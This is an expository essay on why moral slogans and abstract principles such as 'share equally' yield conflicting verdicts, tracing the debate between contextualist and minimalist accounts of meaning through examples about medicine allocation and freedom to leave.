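# Context Sensitivity and Indeterminacy in Moral Slogans and Abstract Ethical Principles

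## One sentence, several verdicts: the distinctions needed

People who endorse the same slogan or principle, such as "Black lives matter", "Believe women" or "Treat people equally", often disagree about what it means or what it requires people to do. Philosophers have two main explanations. One, from the philosophy of language, is that speakers may use the same sentence to say different things in different settings. The other, from ethics, is that a general principle may have a clear meaning and still decide few particular cases. Both explanations can be true at once, and people easily mistake one for the other, so it helps to begin with a case small enough to count.

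Forty doses of a medicine arrive for two villages, with an instruction to share them equally. Village A has 100 inhabitants, 30 of them sick. Village B has 300 inhabitants, 10 of them sick. An official who treats each village as one claimant sends 20 doses to each. A clerk who counts inhabitants sends one dose for every ten people, so A gets 10 and B gets 30. A nurse who counts patients sends 30 to A and 10 to B. All three have the same figures and have done the arithmetic correctly, and each can sincerely say that the shares are equal.

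Health planners face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Beyond Individual Triage*, Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) imagined a government with 1,000 new ventilators to divide among four regions during the Covid-19 pandemic. A lottery would give every region the same expected number. Dividing them by population would give 17 percent to the rural region, which is the least populous. Pugh and colleagues prefer to divide them by each region's shortage of intensive-care beds per head, which would give the rural region 49 percent. They discuss all three rules as ones an egalitarian might want. Another possible rule is equal shares per missing bed. On their figures, the rural region accounts for 1,900 of the 5,200 missing beds, so it would get about 37 percent.

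People also disagreed about fair shares outside the journals. Pugh and colleagues cite a report that NHS England told hospital chiefs in March 2020 to expect ventilators to go where the immediate need was greatest, "on a fair share basis", while some medical professionals wanted them shared out per head. COVAX, the international scheme for distributing Covid-19 vaccines, initially allocated doses in proportion to population, enough for up to 20 percent of each country's people. Manriquez Roa, Holzer and colleagues interviewed twelve experts for *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021), and some objected that proportional shares ignore need.

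The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) describes "equal" as an incomplete predicate that always raises the question "equal in what respect?" Aristotle's account of proportional equality leaves that question open. If two parties have some relevant quality in the amounts X and Y, and receive shares X′ and Y′, the division is proportionally equal when X/Y = X′/Y′. Suppose 40 units are divided between two villages, one with 100 inhabitants and 30 patients, the other with 300 inhabitants and 10 patients. Dividing by inhabitants gives them 10 and 30 units (100/300 = 10/30), dividing by patients gives them 30 and 10 (30/10 = 30/10), and counting each village as one gives them 20 each (1/1 = 20/20). All three divisions satisfy the formula, which doesn't specify which quantity to use.

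### Meaning, content and what a speaker conveys

Before asking what has gone wrong between the official and the nurse, we have to separate three things that people ordinarily call "meaning". The sentence "I am hungry" is the usual example. Its standing meaning is the same for every English speaker: whoever utters it says that he or she is hungry at that moment. Its content is what a speaker says with it on a particular occasion, which can be true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* explains that when John utters the sentence, the content is that John is hungry, and when Mary utters it, the content is that Mary is. Philosophers who follow David Kaplan treat the standing meaning as a function, called a character, that takes a context and returns a content. Many philosophers call the content a proposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's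 *Theories of Meaning* describes one main job of a semantic theory as explaining how the meanings of the words and the context together determine it.

A speaker can convey much more than the content of a sentence. If John says "I am hungry" to a host at nine in the evening, the host will probably take it as a request for dinner. John has not said that dinner is late, but the host infers it from his mentioning hunger at all. Paul Grice, the philosopher who gave the standard account of such inferences, called what a speaker conveys this way an implicature. A host who replies "I'm sure you are, but we eat at ten" accepts the content and declines the request, which suggests that the two are different.

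The same layers appear in "The doses should be shared equally". (The declarative form matters a little, since a bare command is neither true nor false.) Its standing meaning is roughly that the shares should match in some respect. After an hour's discussion of patient numbers at a meeting, a speaker may well be using it to say that the shares should match per patient. If the speaker is looking at an official whose family lives in village B, the remark may also convey a suspicion. Whether "per patient" belongs to the content or only to what the speaker conveys is a hard question that divides contextualists, who think that context shapes the content of many ordinary sentences, from minimalists, who limit that influence to a short list of words such as "I" and "today".

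### Five explanations of the split

Suppose, then, that the official and the nurse both say "share equally" but divide the doses differently. At least five things could explain the difference, and who has made a mistake, if anyone, depends on which explanation is right.

When one sentence gets several verdicts, most people's first explanation is ambiguity. A word is ambiguous when it has more than one conventional meaning, as "bank" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes several tests. One is to use the word once in both senses. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a bad joke because "light" has to mean both "not dark" and "not heavy". Another is to see whether an apparent contradiction can be true. "That bank isn't a bank" can be, but "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" can't, even though some aunts are on the mother's side and others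 on the father's. Aristotle proposed looking for one definition that covers every use, and positing an ambiguity only if the search fails.

"Equal" is unlikely to be ambiguous. "The villages' shares and the patients' waiting times were equal" doesn't sound odd, as sentences often do when they use one word in two senses at once, and "the same in some respect" covers all the uses discussed here. If the word were ambiguous, the official and the nurse would agree only on the wording, like two friends who agree to meet at "the bank" when one means a riverbank and the other a financial institution. A speaker could always clear up the confusion by saying which sense he or she had in mind.

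Context sensitivity is easy to confuse with this because it also lets one sentence have several contents, but the word has a single meaning and context supplies the rest. "I" refers to a different person when a different speaker uses it, yet it needs only one dictionary entry. Donaldson and Lepore's *Context-Sensitivity* reviews the tests philosophers have proposed. One uses indirect reports. If Bob Dole says "I'm Italian", nobody else can report this with "Bob Dole said that I am Italian", so "I" depends on context. This test seems to miss some cases, however. Anyone can report that John said it was raining without knowing where John was, although the truth of his remark depends on the place. Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne therefore prefer to ask about agreement. When one person says "I'm happy" and another says "I'm not happy", no one would report a disagreement. When John and Herman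 each say "It's raining" in different cities, it is odd to report that they agree that it is raining.

If "equally" behaves like that, the official and the nurse have said different things. Each may have spoken truly, and they only appeared to agree. But it sounds natural to say "The official and the nurse agree that the doses should be shared equally; they disagree about how", which is some evidence that they have said the same thing. The evidence is modest because philosophers still argue about which of these tests work, and because the result depends on the setting. If the two were speaking in separate meetings, one about treating village councils alike and the other about treating patients alike, the official's "Twenty each is equal" would no longer clearly contradict the nurse's "Twenty each is not equal".

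Vague words have borderline cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* divides into two kinds. A boy is a relative borderline case of "obese" if his mother cannot tell by looking but could settle the matter by calculating his body mass index. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible inquiry would settle it. Only absolute borderline cases show that the problem is the word rather than the evidence, so the test for vagueness is whether better evidence would help. "Sick" is vague by this test. A blood test might settle the case of a feverish child, but a man with the last traces of a cough may be neither clearly sick nor clearly well, whatever the tests show. A speaker can resolve ambiguity by deciding what to mean, but this does not remove vagueness, since nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it.

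When two people disagree over an absolute borderline case, the entry recommends that both become agnostic, since neither has evidence that could support a belief. It notes that William James was more permissive when the question was momentous and the choice forced. Agnosticism is awkward advice for someone who has to decide how many doses to send, but in the villages example the doubtful cases make very little difference. Suppose A has five doubtful cases in addition to its 30 patients. Counting them gives A 35 of 45 patients, and so 31 doses instead of 30. Vagueness in "sick" changes the allocation by only one dose, so it cannot explain a swing from 10 to 30.

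Underspecification explains that swing much better. A statement is underspecified when it has one meaning that many different states of affairs would satisfy. The encyclopedia's entry on ambiguity gives the example of someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says "I am going to visit one of my sisters", which is frustrating but not unclear. The test is to add the missing detail and see whether it selects among several meanings or narrows a single one. "My aunt, on my mother's side" only narrows, and so does "equally, per patient". On this explanation, the official and the nurse understand the instruction in the same way and both obey it. They disagree about something the instruction left open, which a dictionary cannot settle, so they will need an argument about medicine or fairness.

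They may not see it like that. In the same entry, a diner orders filet mignon, receives it raw and protests "that's not what I meant", although the order never mentioned cooking and the same words would properly bring raw meat at a butcher's. Someone who took it for granted that doses are for patients will feel misread in the same way. When no earlier conversation fills in the instruction, underspecification still seems the best diagnosis. The drawback is that "the same in some respect" requires very little, and some philosophers have concluded that principles of equality require nothing at all.

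Indeterminacy is a stronger claim than any of these. It means that there is no fact about which of several answers is correct, not just that nobody knows it. This differs from underspecification, as the example of the sisters shows. The sentence leaves open which sister the speaker will visit, but there may still be a definite fact about it. Similarly, the nurse could be right that patients are what matters, even though the instruction never mentioned them. The test for indeterminacy is whether the question would stay open for someone who knew everything relevant: the speaker's intentions, the language, the condition of the villages and every moral consideration that bears on the choice. If it would, the official and the nurse are both wrong to call their own division the correct one, and someone must choose on another basis, perhaps by a vote.

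People tend to declare a question indeterminate too early because nobody knows everything that might settle it. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness gives the example of a snake's tail, which begins where the rib cage ends. Asking where the tail begins seems silly to people who don't know this. Vagueness is not the only source of indeterminacy. Solum (2010), in *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction*, allows that the drafters of a legal text may choose an ambiguous word on purpose, so that there is no fact about which sense is right.

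A single sentence can have several of these features at once. In "Share the doses equally among the sick", "sick" is vague and "equally" is underspecified, and in the middle of a conversation the sentence's content may also depend on context. So anyone explaining a dispute over a phrase usually has to show that one of the five features produces the dispute, not just that the phrase has that feature.

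### Slogans, abstract principles and two questions

"Share equally" instructs a few people about one delivery, but the phrases that cause lasting public disagreement are wider in scope. A slogan is a short, repeatable phrase that states or urges a moral or political position and marks support for a group or cause. Reboul, in *Slogans and Education*, traces the word to the Gaelic for a clan's battle-cry and holds that a slogan is meant primarily to get people to act and only secondarily to inform them. Reboul would reserve the term for phrases that give some justification along with the command, and calls a bare imperative such as "Workers of all countries, unite" a motto, but ordinary usage covers both. Reboul also reports the philosopher Israel Scheffler's useful distinction between a slogan's literal sense and its practical purport. Taken literally, "We teach children, not subjects" is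 hard to defend, since nobody can teach a child without teaching the child something. Its purport, that teachers should care more about pupils and less about the syllabus, may be good advice in some schools.

An abstract principle is a general moral statement that leaves out most details of the cases it is meant to govern. One example is "All human beings are of equal worth," which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on equality describes as widely accepted but too abstract to supply a clear moral standard until someone makes it concrete. It leaves open whether people should be treated the same, because in Ronald Dworkin's distinction, treating people as equals, with the same concern and respect, does not always require giving them equal treatment. The same words can serve as slogan and principle, as when "Treat people equally" appears both on a placard and in a court's reasoning.

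A principle's practical content is the set of verdicts it yields on particular cases once the non-moral facts are given. In the village case, those facts are all given. "Share equally" has some practical content there, since it rules out sending all 40 doses to one village, which would be unequal by any of the three counts. But it doesn't determine whether the split should be 20 and 20, 10 and 30, or 30 and 10, whereas "Share equally per patient" selects exactly one of these.

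We can ask what a person says by using any such phrase, and then how much that meaning settles. Lawyers have long had to separate two similar questions. Solum calls finding the linguistic meaning of a legal text "interpretation" and giving the text legal effect "construction". For example, the First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids Congress to make laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and American courts have built rules about billboards on that clause which could not be derived from its words alone. The two tasks also call for different evidence. For Solum, linguistic meaning is a fact about how people use words, and one cannot establish it by arguing that it would be morally better if the words meant something else. The parallel is limited because courts have the authority to construct a constitution but not a slogan.

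The medicine example shows that settling what a sentence means may not settle the verdict. Suppose everyone agrees that "equally" means "equally per patient", and only 20 doses arrive, so village A gets 15 and village B gets 5. But A has 30 patients, and the instruction does not determine which 15 of them to treat. The nurse could hold a lottery, treat people in the order they come, or choose those most likely to recover, and Pugh and colleagues show that such rules can favour different people.

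People can also reach the same verdict from different interpretations. If each village had 200 inhabitants and 20 patients, each would get 20 doses under all three ways of counting, and the official and the nurse could load the lorry together without discovering that they had meant different things.

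## The contextualist case: context helps fix what a sentence says

The official and the nurse could both have said something true if "equally" contributed something different in each conversation. Contextualists think this happens with many ordinary words, not just obvious cases like "I" and "today". Their best-known example, from the philosopher Charles Travis, concerns a tree.

Pia owns a Japanese maple with reddish-brown leaves, and she paints the leaves green. A friend who is decorating a stage set asks if she has any green leaves. "The leaves on my tree are green," Pia says, and this seems true. Another friend, who is studying the chemistry of green leaves, asks the same thing and gets the same answer, which now seems false. (In Travis's original story, Pia's first remark includes the word "now" and her second doesn't. Hansen, in *Just What Is It That Makes Travis’s Examples So Different,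 So Appealing?*, objects that the different wording makes the comparison unfair, and gives the version above.)

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Pia utters the same sentence twice, with the same standing meaning, about the same tree.
2. The leaves do not change between the two utterances.
3. What she says is true the first time and false the second.
4. If two utterances have the same content and describe the same facts, either both are true or both are false.

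So the two utterances must differ in content. No pronoun or other obviously context-sensitive word accounts for the difference, and contextualists conclude that the conversation has affected the content in some other way.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Agustin Vicente thinks that "leaves" has two related meanings, leaves as they look and leaves as they are by nature, and that Pia's friends bring out different ones. Semantic relativists hold that a single content can be true relative to one setting and false relative to another. Minimalists deny that the truth of what Pia says changes, and attribute the difference to what she conveys. The botany is also open to question. Ziółkowski (2021), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Color Adjectives and Folk Intuitions*, notes that Japanese maple leaves contain chlorophyll despite their colour, so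 a chemist might count them as green anyway, though the paint would presumably interfere with the study.

The word "short" avoids that complication. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George says "Mark is short" about a man who is 185 centimetres tall. George seems right if the conversation is about the average height of basketball players, but wrong if it is about the average height of Americans.

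### Testing the judgments

The argument depends on hearers judging one utterance true and the other false. Travis took these to be the judgments a reasonable person would make. Hansen worried that readers might just be following Travis, who tells them the right answer and shows them both stories together. Hansen and Chemla (2013), in *Experimenting on contextualism*, tested such stories without Travis's commentary, asking 39 people to make 44 judgments each on a sliding scale. In one story, a refrigerator is empty except for a puddle of milk at the bottom. For Travis, "There's milk in the refrigerator" is false when the hearer wants some for his coffee, and true when the hearer has just cleaned it. Ratings for the milk and colour stories moved in the direction Travis expected, even when participants were seeing a story of that type for the first time.

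Ziółkowski repeated the colour stories with a much larger sample, 732 people in the first experiment. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that Pia's claim was true. For the version each person read first, the average was 3.62 when she spoke to the decorator and 2.65 when she spoke to the chemist. Ratings for a story about painted walls shifted less, from 4.75 to 4.15, so people still tended to agree in the unfavourable setting. Ratings for a story about apples shifted in the opposite direction to the contextualist prediction, averaging 3.30 where contextualists expected agreement and 3.98 where they expected disagreement.

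This supports contextualism less than contextualists might have hoped. Their argument needs a change from true to false, but the average rating crossed the midpoint of the scale in only one of the four colour stories, the one about the leaves. Ratings for that story also varied widely, so a fair number of people probably thought that Pia had told the chemist the truth.

Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz, in *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*, tested Vicente's proposal by removing the noun. If "leaves" causes the shift, "These are green" shouldn't produce it. Among 431 participants, the averages for "These leaves are green" were 3.63 with the decorator and 2.52 with the chemist. For "These are green" they were 3.78 and 2.36, so the gap was slightly larger without the noun. But participants may have supplied "leaves" in thought. The researchers ran two further studies to address this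 possibility, and they describe their overall evidence against Vicente as preliminary.

The evidence for contextualism is weaker for some words than for "green". Grindrod, Andow and Hansen report that experiments have mostly failed to support contextualism about "know". A philosopher who wants to make the argument about "free" or "equal" therefore can't rely on the leaves example alone.

### "Everyone is free to leave"

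Suppose a government issues a passport to any adult who applies and prevents no one from leaving except 9,000 convicted prisoners. But a passport and a bus ticket together cost more than the poorest families earn in a year. On Monday, in a parliamentary debate about abolishing the old exit permits, a minister says, "Everyone is free to leave." Most listeners would accept this, and an opponent who brought up the prisoners would seem to be quibbling. On Tuesday, a committee asks why families in a drought district have not gone abroad to find work, and the minister repeats the sentence. Now it seems false, although neither the law nor anyone's income has changed.

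This judgment is less certain than the one about "short", because some people will insist that a family without the bus fare is free to leave but unable to. They may be expressing a view about what freedom is, which no fact about the conversation would settle. The context-shifting argument concerns a listener who accepts the minister's sentence on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday. It does not explain why two committee members disagree about the sentence on Tuesday, unless they take different things for granted.

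Two parts of the sentence seem to shift. "Everyone" leaves out the prisoners on Monday, and "free" concerns legal barriers on Monday but also money on Tuesday. Borg and Fisher (2021), in *Semantic content and utterance context*, discuss a similar sentence from a J. K. Rowling speech, "I was set free". Arguably, Rowling's sentence has no complete content until the context supplies what she was set free from, here something like the fear of failure.

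The effect on "everyone" is more familiar. Donaldson and Lepore note that someone who looks into a cupboard and sighs "All the peaches are rotten" is unlikely to mean every peach in the world. The speaker means the peaches in the cupboard, or perhaps the kitchen. Philosophers call this domain restriction, and it explains why the prisoners don't make the minister's remark false on Monday. But it cannot explain what goes wrong on Tuesday. Even if "everyone" covers only the families in the drought district, each of them may still lawfully go, so the remark stays true unless "free" changes as well.

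### Silent words or free additions

Philosophers who agree that context makes these changes disagree about how. One answer is that the grammar of a sentence contains silent elements that work rather like pronouns. Someone who hears "She is late" has to work out whom "she" refers to. According to Stanley, in *Semantics in Context*, someone who hears "every bottle" similarly has to work out which bottles are meant, but the element that requires this is silent.

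Stanley attaches this element to the noun and writes it as f(i). Context assigns an object to i, and it assigns to f a function from objects to properties. In the minister's sentence, i could be the country, and f could take a country to the property of living there outside prison. "Everyone" then covers whatever is a person and also has that property. A theorist of this kind could add a slot for obstacles to "free", which would give the sentence this underlying structure:

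*Every (person, f(i)) is free (from x) to leave.*

On Monday x is legal barriers, and on Tuesday it is legal barriers and costs, so the minister says something true on Monday and false on Tuesday. The conversation affects what the sentence says only by filling slots in its grammar.

Nobody can see or hear these slots, which is an obvious reason to doubt them. Stanley's main evidence for them is the binding argument. Suppose the students in a class take different exams, and the teacher says, "Every student answered every question." This naturally means that each student answered every question on his or her own exam, so the relevant questions vary with the student. In "Every student brought a pen that she liked", the pronoun "she" makes the pens vary with the student. Stanley argues that something must likewise make the questions vary, and since no audible word does, a silent variable must.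 The minister's sentence works the same way. The word "everyone" in "In every country the delegation visited, everyone was free to leave" naturally means everyone in the country in question.

François Recanati, a leading contextualist, thinks the argument is fallacious. It uses a long sentence to show that a short one contains a variable, but the extra words at the front may have introduced that variable. If so, "Everyone is free to leave" might contain no silent variable when it stands alone. Other critics object that the argument implies far too many variables. "Wherever you go, two and two make four" is a fine sentence, yet few people would conclude that "two and two make four" contains a silent variable for places.

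Stanley replies that finding fault with the argument isn't enough. In its most cautious version, the argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a critic also has to offer another explanation of why the questions vary with the students. This is a fair demand, but it leaves the silent variables as a hypothesis whose support depends on the rival explanations being worse.

The main rival is free enrichment, which Recanati, Robyn Carston, and Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson defend in different forms. Recanati distinguishes saturation from modulation. Saturation supplies a value that a word requires, as when a hearer works out who "she" is. Modulation adjusts the content although no word requires it, and free enrichment is the kind of modulation that makes a word apply more narrowly. On this account, Monday's listeners narrow "everyone" to residents outside prison and "free" to "legally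 free", though the grammar doesn't require them to. Carston calls the result an explicature, and it is part of what the minister directly says. An implicature, such as a hint that complaints about the permits are out of date, is communicated in addition to the explicature.

In their relevance theory, Sperber and Wilson also propose that hearers stop at the interpretation that satisfies their expectation of relevance with the least effort. In a debate about exit permits, everyone is already thinking about the law, so "legally free" comes to mind easily. On Tuesday the committee has been hearing about family incomes, and that interpretation would make the minister's answer nearly useless.

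Both approaches can therefore give the same verdicts on Monday and Tuesday. They differ over additions for which the sentence has no plausible slot. Suppose that anyone who emigrates loses the right to return, and that parliament has discussed this for an hour when the minister says that everyone is free to leave. A defender of free enrichment can say that the discussion has narrowed "leave" to "leave with the right to come back", which makes the remark false.

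Stanley could respond that the minister conveys the right to return without saying it, that a visible word has a more complicated meaning than it appears to have, or that the sentence contains another silent element. He uses "John had breakfast this morning" to illustrate how hearers might only assume the extra information. People take it for granted that John ate in the normal way, but they wouldn't call the sentence false if they learned that someone had spoon-fed him. Stanley thinks an opponent must rule out all three responses for every example. That is a lot of work, but a theory with so many possible responses is also hard to test.

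Stanley's objection to free enrichment is that nothing seems to limit it. A speaker can use "Every Frenchman is seated" to say that every Frenchman in the classroom is seated, but never to say that every Frenchman or Dutchman is seated. If hearers add whatever is useful in the conversation, it is hard to see why they can't add the Dutchmen. Stanley's variables explain this, because combining "Frenchman" with a further property can only make the group smaller. Likewise, the minister can't use "Everyone is free to leave" to say that everyone is free to leave and to vote, even if the conversation has been about voting.

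A related objection is that if the meanings of words don't govern what context adds, it is hard to say when a speaker has misused them. A minister challenged over a statement, for example, could claim to have had some convenient restriction in mind.

Defenders of free enrichment can partly answer this objection. Recanati's definition excludes the Dutchmen, because free enrichment only narrows a group and including them would widen it. But Recanati also recognises loosening, which does widen what a word applies to, as in "The ATM swallowed my credit card". Defenders therefore still have to explain why hearers can't loosen "Frenchman" to include the Dutch. The least-effort rule may help, because hearers can't easily get from "Frenchman" to Dutchmen. But that would only make the interpretation unlikely, and Stanley's point is that it seems impossible. Hall (2008), in *Free enrichment or hidden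 indexicals?*, defends free enrichment against the objection, and Carston and Hall (2017), in *Contextual effects on explicature*, argue that any theory of how people understand utterances needs it.

Borg and Fisher raise a further difficulty about how much detail enrichment should add. If the minister said that everyone is *legally* free to leave, someone can ask whether that means under this week's rules or next week's, and then invent two conversations in which the answer matters. Contextualists can reply that the content only has to rule out possibilities relevant to the conversation, though it may be hard to say in general which possibilities those are.

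### Moderate and radical contextualism

Contextualists also disagree about how many words behave like this. Moderate contextualists add some expressions, such as "tall", "ready" and "everyone", to the short list of obvious ones. Radical contextualists think that nearly every expression is context-sensitive, and that no rule could state in advance how its contribution will vary. Stanley is a moderate contextualist in this broad sense. But philosophers often reserve the label "contextualist" for defenders of free enrichment, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Language in Context* presents Stanley's view as a way to avoid both minimalism and contextualism.

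Travis is the best-known radical contextualist. As Hansen explains the view, English words have stable meanings, but these only constrain what a speaker can use the words to say. What someone says on an occasion is whatever a reasonable judge would understand by the words, and no finite list of features of the context determines what that is. Travis allows that arithmetic may be an exception, since "The number is even" is true of the number four in any conversation.

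The case for going this far is that ordinary nouns also shift with context. Stanley begins with the claim that every competent speaker knows the truth conditions of "Some philosophers are from New York" and knows, for example, that it is false if no philosopher in the world comes from New York. Longworth disputes this in *Prospects for a Truth-Conditional Account of Standing Meaning*. At a detention centre for troublesome philosophers on Mars, the sentence might concern only the philosophers on Mars.

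Domain restriction would handle that, but "philosopher" is harder. In a comparison of intellectual life in New York and Paris, the word might apply to anyone who thinks deeply, while at an academic conference it might apply only to people with posts in philosophy departments. Specifying "professional philosopher" doesn't end the variation, since people can still ask whether a member of a law department who writes for philosophy journals counts, and how many papers are enough. If almost every noun needs a silent slot for such standards, it becomes less plausible that the slots are a discovery about grammar. Cappelen and Lepore, who are minimalists, use this sort of reasoning to argue that moderate contextualism is unstable.

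Donaldson and Lepore accuse Travis, a radical contextualist, of inconsistency. Travis holds that "The leaves are green" can be true because the leaves count as green on the occasion when someone says it. Donaldson and Lepore point out that this amounts to a general rule about how the sentence's truth depends on context, and radical contextualists say nobody can give such a rule. A radical contextualist could answer that the rule is empty because it doesn't specify what counts as green in a theatre or a laboratory.

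Donaldson and Lepore also object to Travis's own use of "green". If Travis is right, "green" in his article must get its content from the context of the article, but he needs it to cover what counts as green in other people's conversations as well. This objection is harder to answer because a theory about every English sentence also applies to the sentences that state it.

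## The minimalist reply: a thin shared meaning and many things said

Minimalists can accept that the minister told parliament something true on Monday and told the committee something false on Tuesday. They deny only that the content of "Everyone is free to leave" changed in between. Some would say that the minister made the same statement twice but conveyed different things with it. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore concede more in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005) by allowing that the minister said different things on the two days. They think it is a mistake to infer from this that the content of the sentence changed.

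They defend two theses. The first, semantic minimalism, is that context affects the content of a sentence only through a short list of obvious words. *Content, Context, and Composition* (Pagin and Pelletier 2007) reproduces the list, which includes pronouns, "this" and "that", adverbs such as "here" and "yesterday", the adjectives "actual" and "present", markers of tense, and a few words like "foreigner" and "imported". It leaves out "every", "know" and "happy", which other theorists treat as context-sensitive. Because "happy" is not on the list, every utterance of "Rudolf is happy" about the same Rudolf at the same time has the same content, namely that Rudolf is happy.

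On this view, the content of the minister's sentence "Everyone is free to leave" concerns every person there is, because "every" isn't on the list. The 9,000 prisoners therefore make it false on Monday as well as on Tuesday, which is odd. Parliament was right in what it accepted, so it must have accepted something else that the minister said.

The second thesis, speech act pluralism, allows for this. Cappelen and Lepore claim in *A Tall Tale* that a speaker who utters a sentence says indefinitely many things, only one of which is the sentence's content. The others need not follow from that content and may contradict it.

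What someone has said also depends partly on who is reporting it. *Liberating Content*, Clapp's (2016) review of Cappelen and Lepore's collected papers, gives an example. Perry, in Palo Alto, says "It's raining." Ernie, who is discussing the Californian drought in New Jersey, reports, "Perry said that California is getting some relief from the drought." Herman is in Palo Alto and wants to get out of a tennis match, so he reports, "Perry said that the weather is crummy for tennis." Each report seems accurate in its own conversation, though neither man could have used the other's report.

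Pagin and Pelletier find some consequences of this hard to believe. For example, on Cappelen and Lepore's view, if a man is a moronic clown, someone who says "That man is shady" about him may have said that the moronic clown is shady, even if the speaker firmly believes the man isn't one.

### Two tests for context sensitivity

Cappelen and Lepore's evidence for the first thesis comes from how easily people can report each other's words. Their first test is the indirect report. If Bob Dole says "I'm Italian", nobody else can accurately report this by saying "Bob Dole said that I'm Italian", so the test counts "I" as context-sensitive. The second test is collective description. If one person truly says "A is F", another truly says "B is F", and a third can then truly say "A and B are both F", that is evidence that "F" contributed the same thing each time.

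Collecting gives the same result for "I". If Sarah-Jane truly says "I am tired" and Rich truly says "I am Canadian", it doesn't follow that anyone can truly say "I am tired and Canadian".

By both tests, however, "tall" is not context-sensitive. Suppose someone in a conversation about giraffes says "Rudolf is tall". A person who doesn't know what kind of animal Rudolf is can still report that the speaker said Rudolf is tall. And after separate conversations about mountains, basketball players and skyscrapers, someone can say that Mount Everest, Kobe Bryant and the Empire State Building are all tall. Most philosophers have taken this as a sign that the tests are flawed, but Cappelen and Lepore accept the result.

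They say that "good" gives the same results, though here the results look less clear. Suppose a football coach says "Mia is good", and someone repeats this to a teacher who is looking for pupils to care for younger children. "The coach said that Mia is good" would mislead the teacher, though a minimalist can still call the report true. But if a priest has said "Tom is good", thinking of Tom's character, "Mia and Tom are both good" will sound like a play on words to anyone who heard both remarks.

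"Free" needs care because it has several senses, and "The museum and the prisoner are both free" is a pun. Even "free to leave" gives mixed results. A committee member can say, "Yesterday the minister told parliament that everyone is free to leave," as minimalists predict. But if the member then calls the minister's statement a lie because the poorest families can't afford the bus, the minister will protest that parliament was discussing permits. They would then be arguing about whether the report was fair, so the report is hardly neutral evidence.

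For the second test, suppose a charity in a neighbouring country pays some villagers' bus fares, and its director says that they are free to leave, meaning that neither the law nor money stops them. A lawyer could say that the villagers and the drought families are all free to leave. The charity's accountant would probably reject the same sentence. A contextualist can explain both reactions, because the standard in the lawyer's conversation is legal, and both groups meet it, while the standard in the accountant's is stricter. The same explanation works for "tall", since a person who says that Everest and Bryant are both tall may mean that each is tall for its kind.

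John Hawthorne raised a further problem using the words "left" and "nearby". Suppose Ann, in Leeds, says "Joe is in a nearby café", and Ben, in Lisbon, tells a friend, "Ann said that Joe is in a nearby café." Ben's report sounds fine although the café is nowhere near him, yet "nearby" obviously depends on a location. Ben's friend seems to take the location from Ann's situation, and hearers might do something similar with the standard for "tall". In their *Reply to Hawthorne*, Cappelen and Lepore agree that these issues are important but deny that they threaten anything in the book. They describe the tests as a way to gather evidence for and against context sensitivity. The tests provide only fairly weak evidence about "good" and "free".

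### Does moderate contextualism collapse?

Cappelen and Lepore also argue against contextualists who want to add only a few words to the list. They claim that any reasoning good enough to admit "tall" will admit everything else. Take "Smith weighs 80 kg". In a conversation about Smith's diet, this seems true if the scales showed 80 kg that morning, before breakfast and without clothes. But it seems false if Smith has since had lunch, is fully dressed, and is about to step into a lift that can carry only another 80 kg. Similarly, "That's a dangerous dog" can seem true of a gentle dog if people are talking about the virus it carries. Cappelen and Lepore say that, with enough ingenuity, anyone can invent such a pair of stories for any sentence.

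Cappelen and Lepore make the same argument about apparently incomplete sentences. Many contextualists hold that "Steel isn't strong enough" is neither true nor false until context supplies what the steel is for. But "Steel isn't strong enough to support the roof" also leaves questions open, such as how long the roof must stay up and at what temperature. If an unanswered question makes the first sentence incomplete, the second is incomplete too, and no amount of added detail will complete it. A moderate contextualist who relies on either argument should therefore become a radical one. Cappelen and Lepore think radical contextualism is hopeless, which leaves minimalism.

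Pagin and Pelletier agree with part of this. A sentence may seem true in one conversation and false in another, but showing which of its words is responsible takes a well-supported theory of the language as a whole. They think this gives moderates a reason to limit how much context sensitivity they accept. A theory can let context supply values for certain words and still obey the strict rule that the meaning of a phrase in a context depends only on the meanings its parts have in that context and on how they combine. On these terms, moderates can add comparative adjectives and domain restriction to the list without also adding every expression that an ingenious example makes seem context-sensitive.

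The collapse argument is strongest against someone whose only evidence is a pair of stories, but Stanley also has the binding argument. The experiments on colour words suggest that good stories are harder to produce than Cappelen and Lepore assume, since the story about apples moved people's judgments in the wrong direction.

*The Excluded Middle* (Bach 2006) answers the argument about incompleteness. "John went to the gym" can be true or false even though it doesn't specify how he got there, what he did, or how long he stayed. But "Steel isn't strong enough" can't be evaluated until we know what the steel is supposed to be strong enough for. Bach admits that it is sometimes hard to tell which kind a sentence is, but this doesn't show that there is only one kind.

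Clapp points out that the argument also causes trouble for Cappelen and Lepore. "Perry said that the weather is crummy for tennis" is accurate when Herman says it and inaccurate when Ernie does. One explanation is that "said that" is context-sensitive, but it isn't on the list, and adding it would require the kind of argument that Cappelen and Lepore reject. If "said that" is not context-sensitive, then either Perry said it or he didn't, whoever is reporting, and the more radical part of speech act pluralism is false. Cappelen and Lepore have conceded that the paper that began this line of work probably makes "said that" context-sensitive. The milder claim, that a speaker can say several things at once, doesn't depend on whether "said that" is context-sensitive.

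### Tall for what?

If the content of "Osama bin Laden is tall" involves no comparison with Saudis or basketball players, what would make it true? Cappelen and Lepore reply that it is true if and only if Osama bin Laden is tall. When opponents press them to say what being tall consists in, they answer that this is a question for metaphysics, and that a theory of meaning doesn't have to explain what tallness is, just as it doesn't have to explain what change is or what makes a joke funny.

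With some reluctance, they suggest four possibilities for what makes a thing tall. It might be tall compared with some class or other, with a privileged class such as its natural kind, with a class determined by its circumstances, or with the average of everything that has a height. The first would make almost everything tall, and they call it very unpromising, but they don't choose among the other three.

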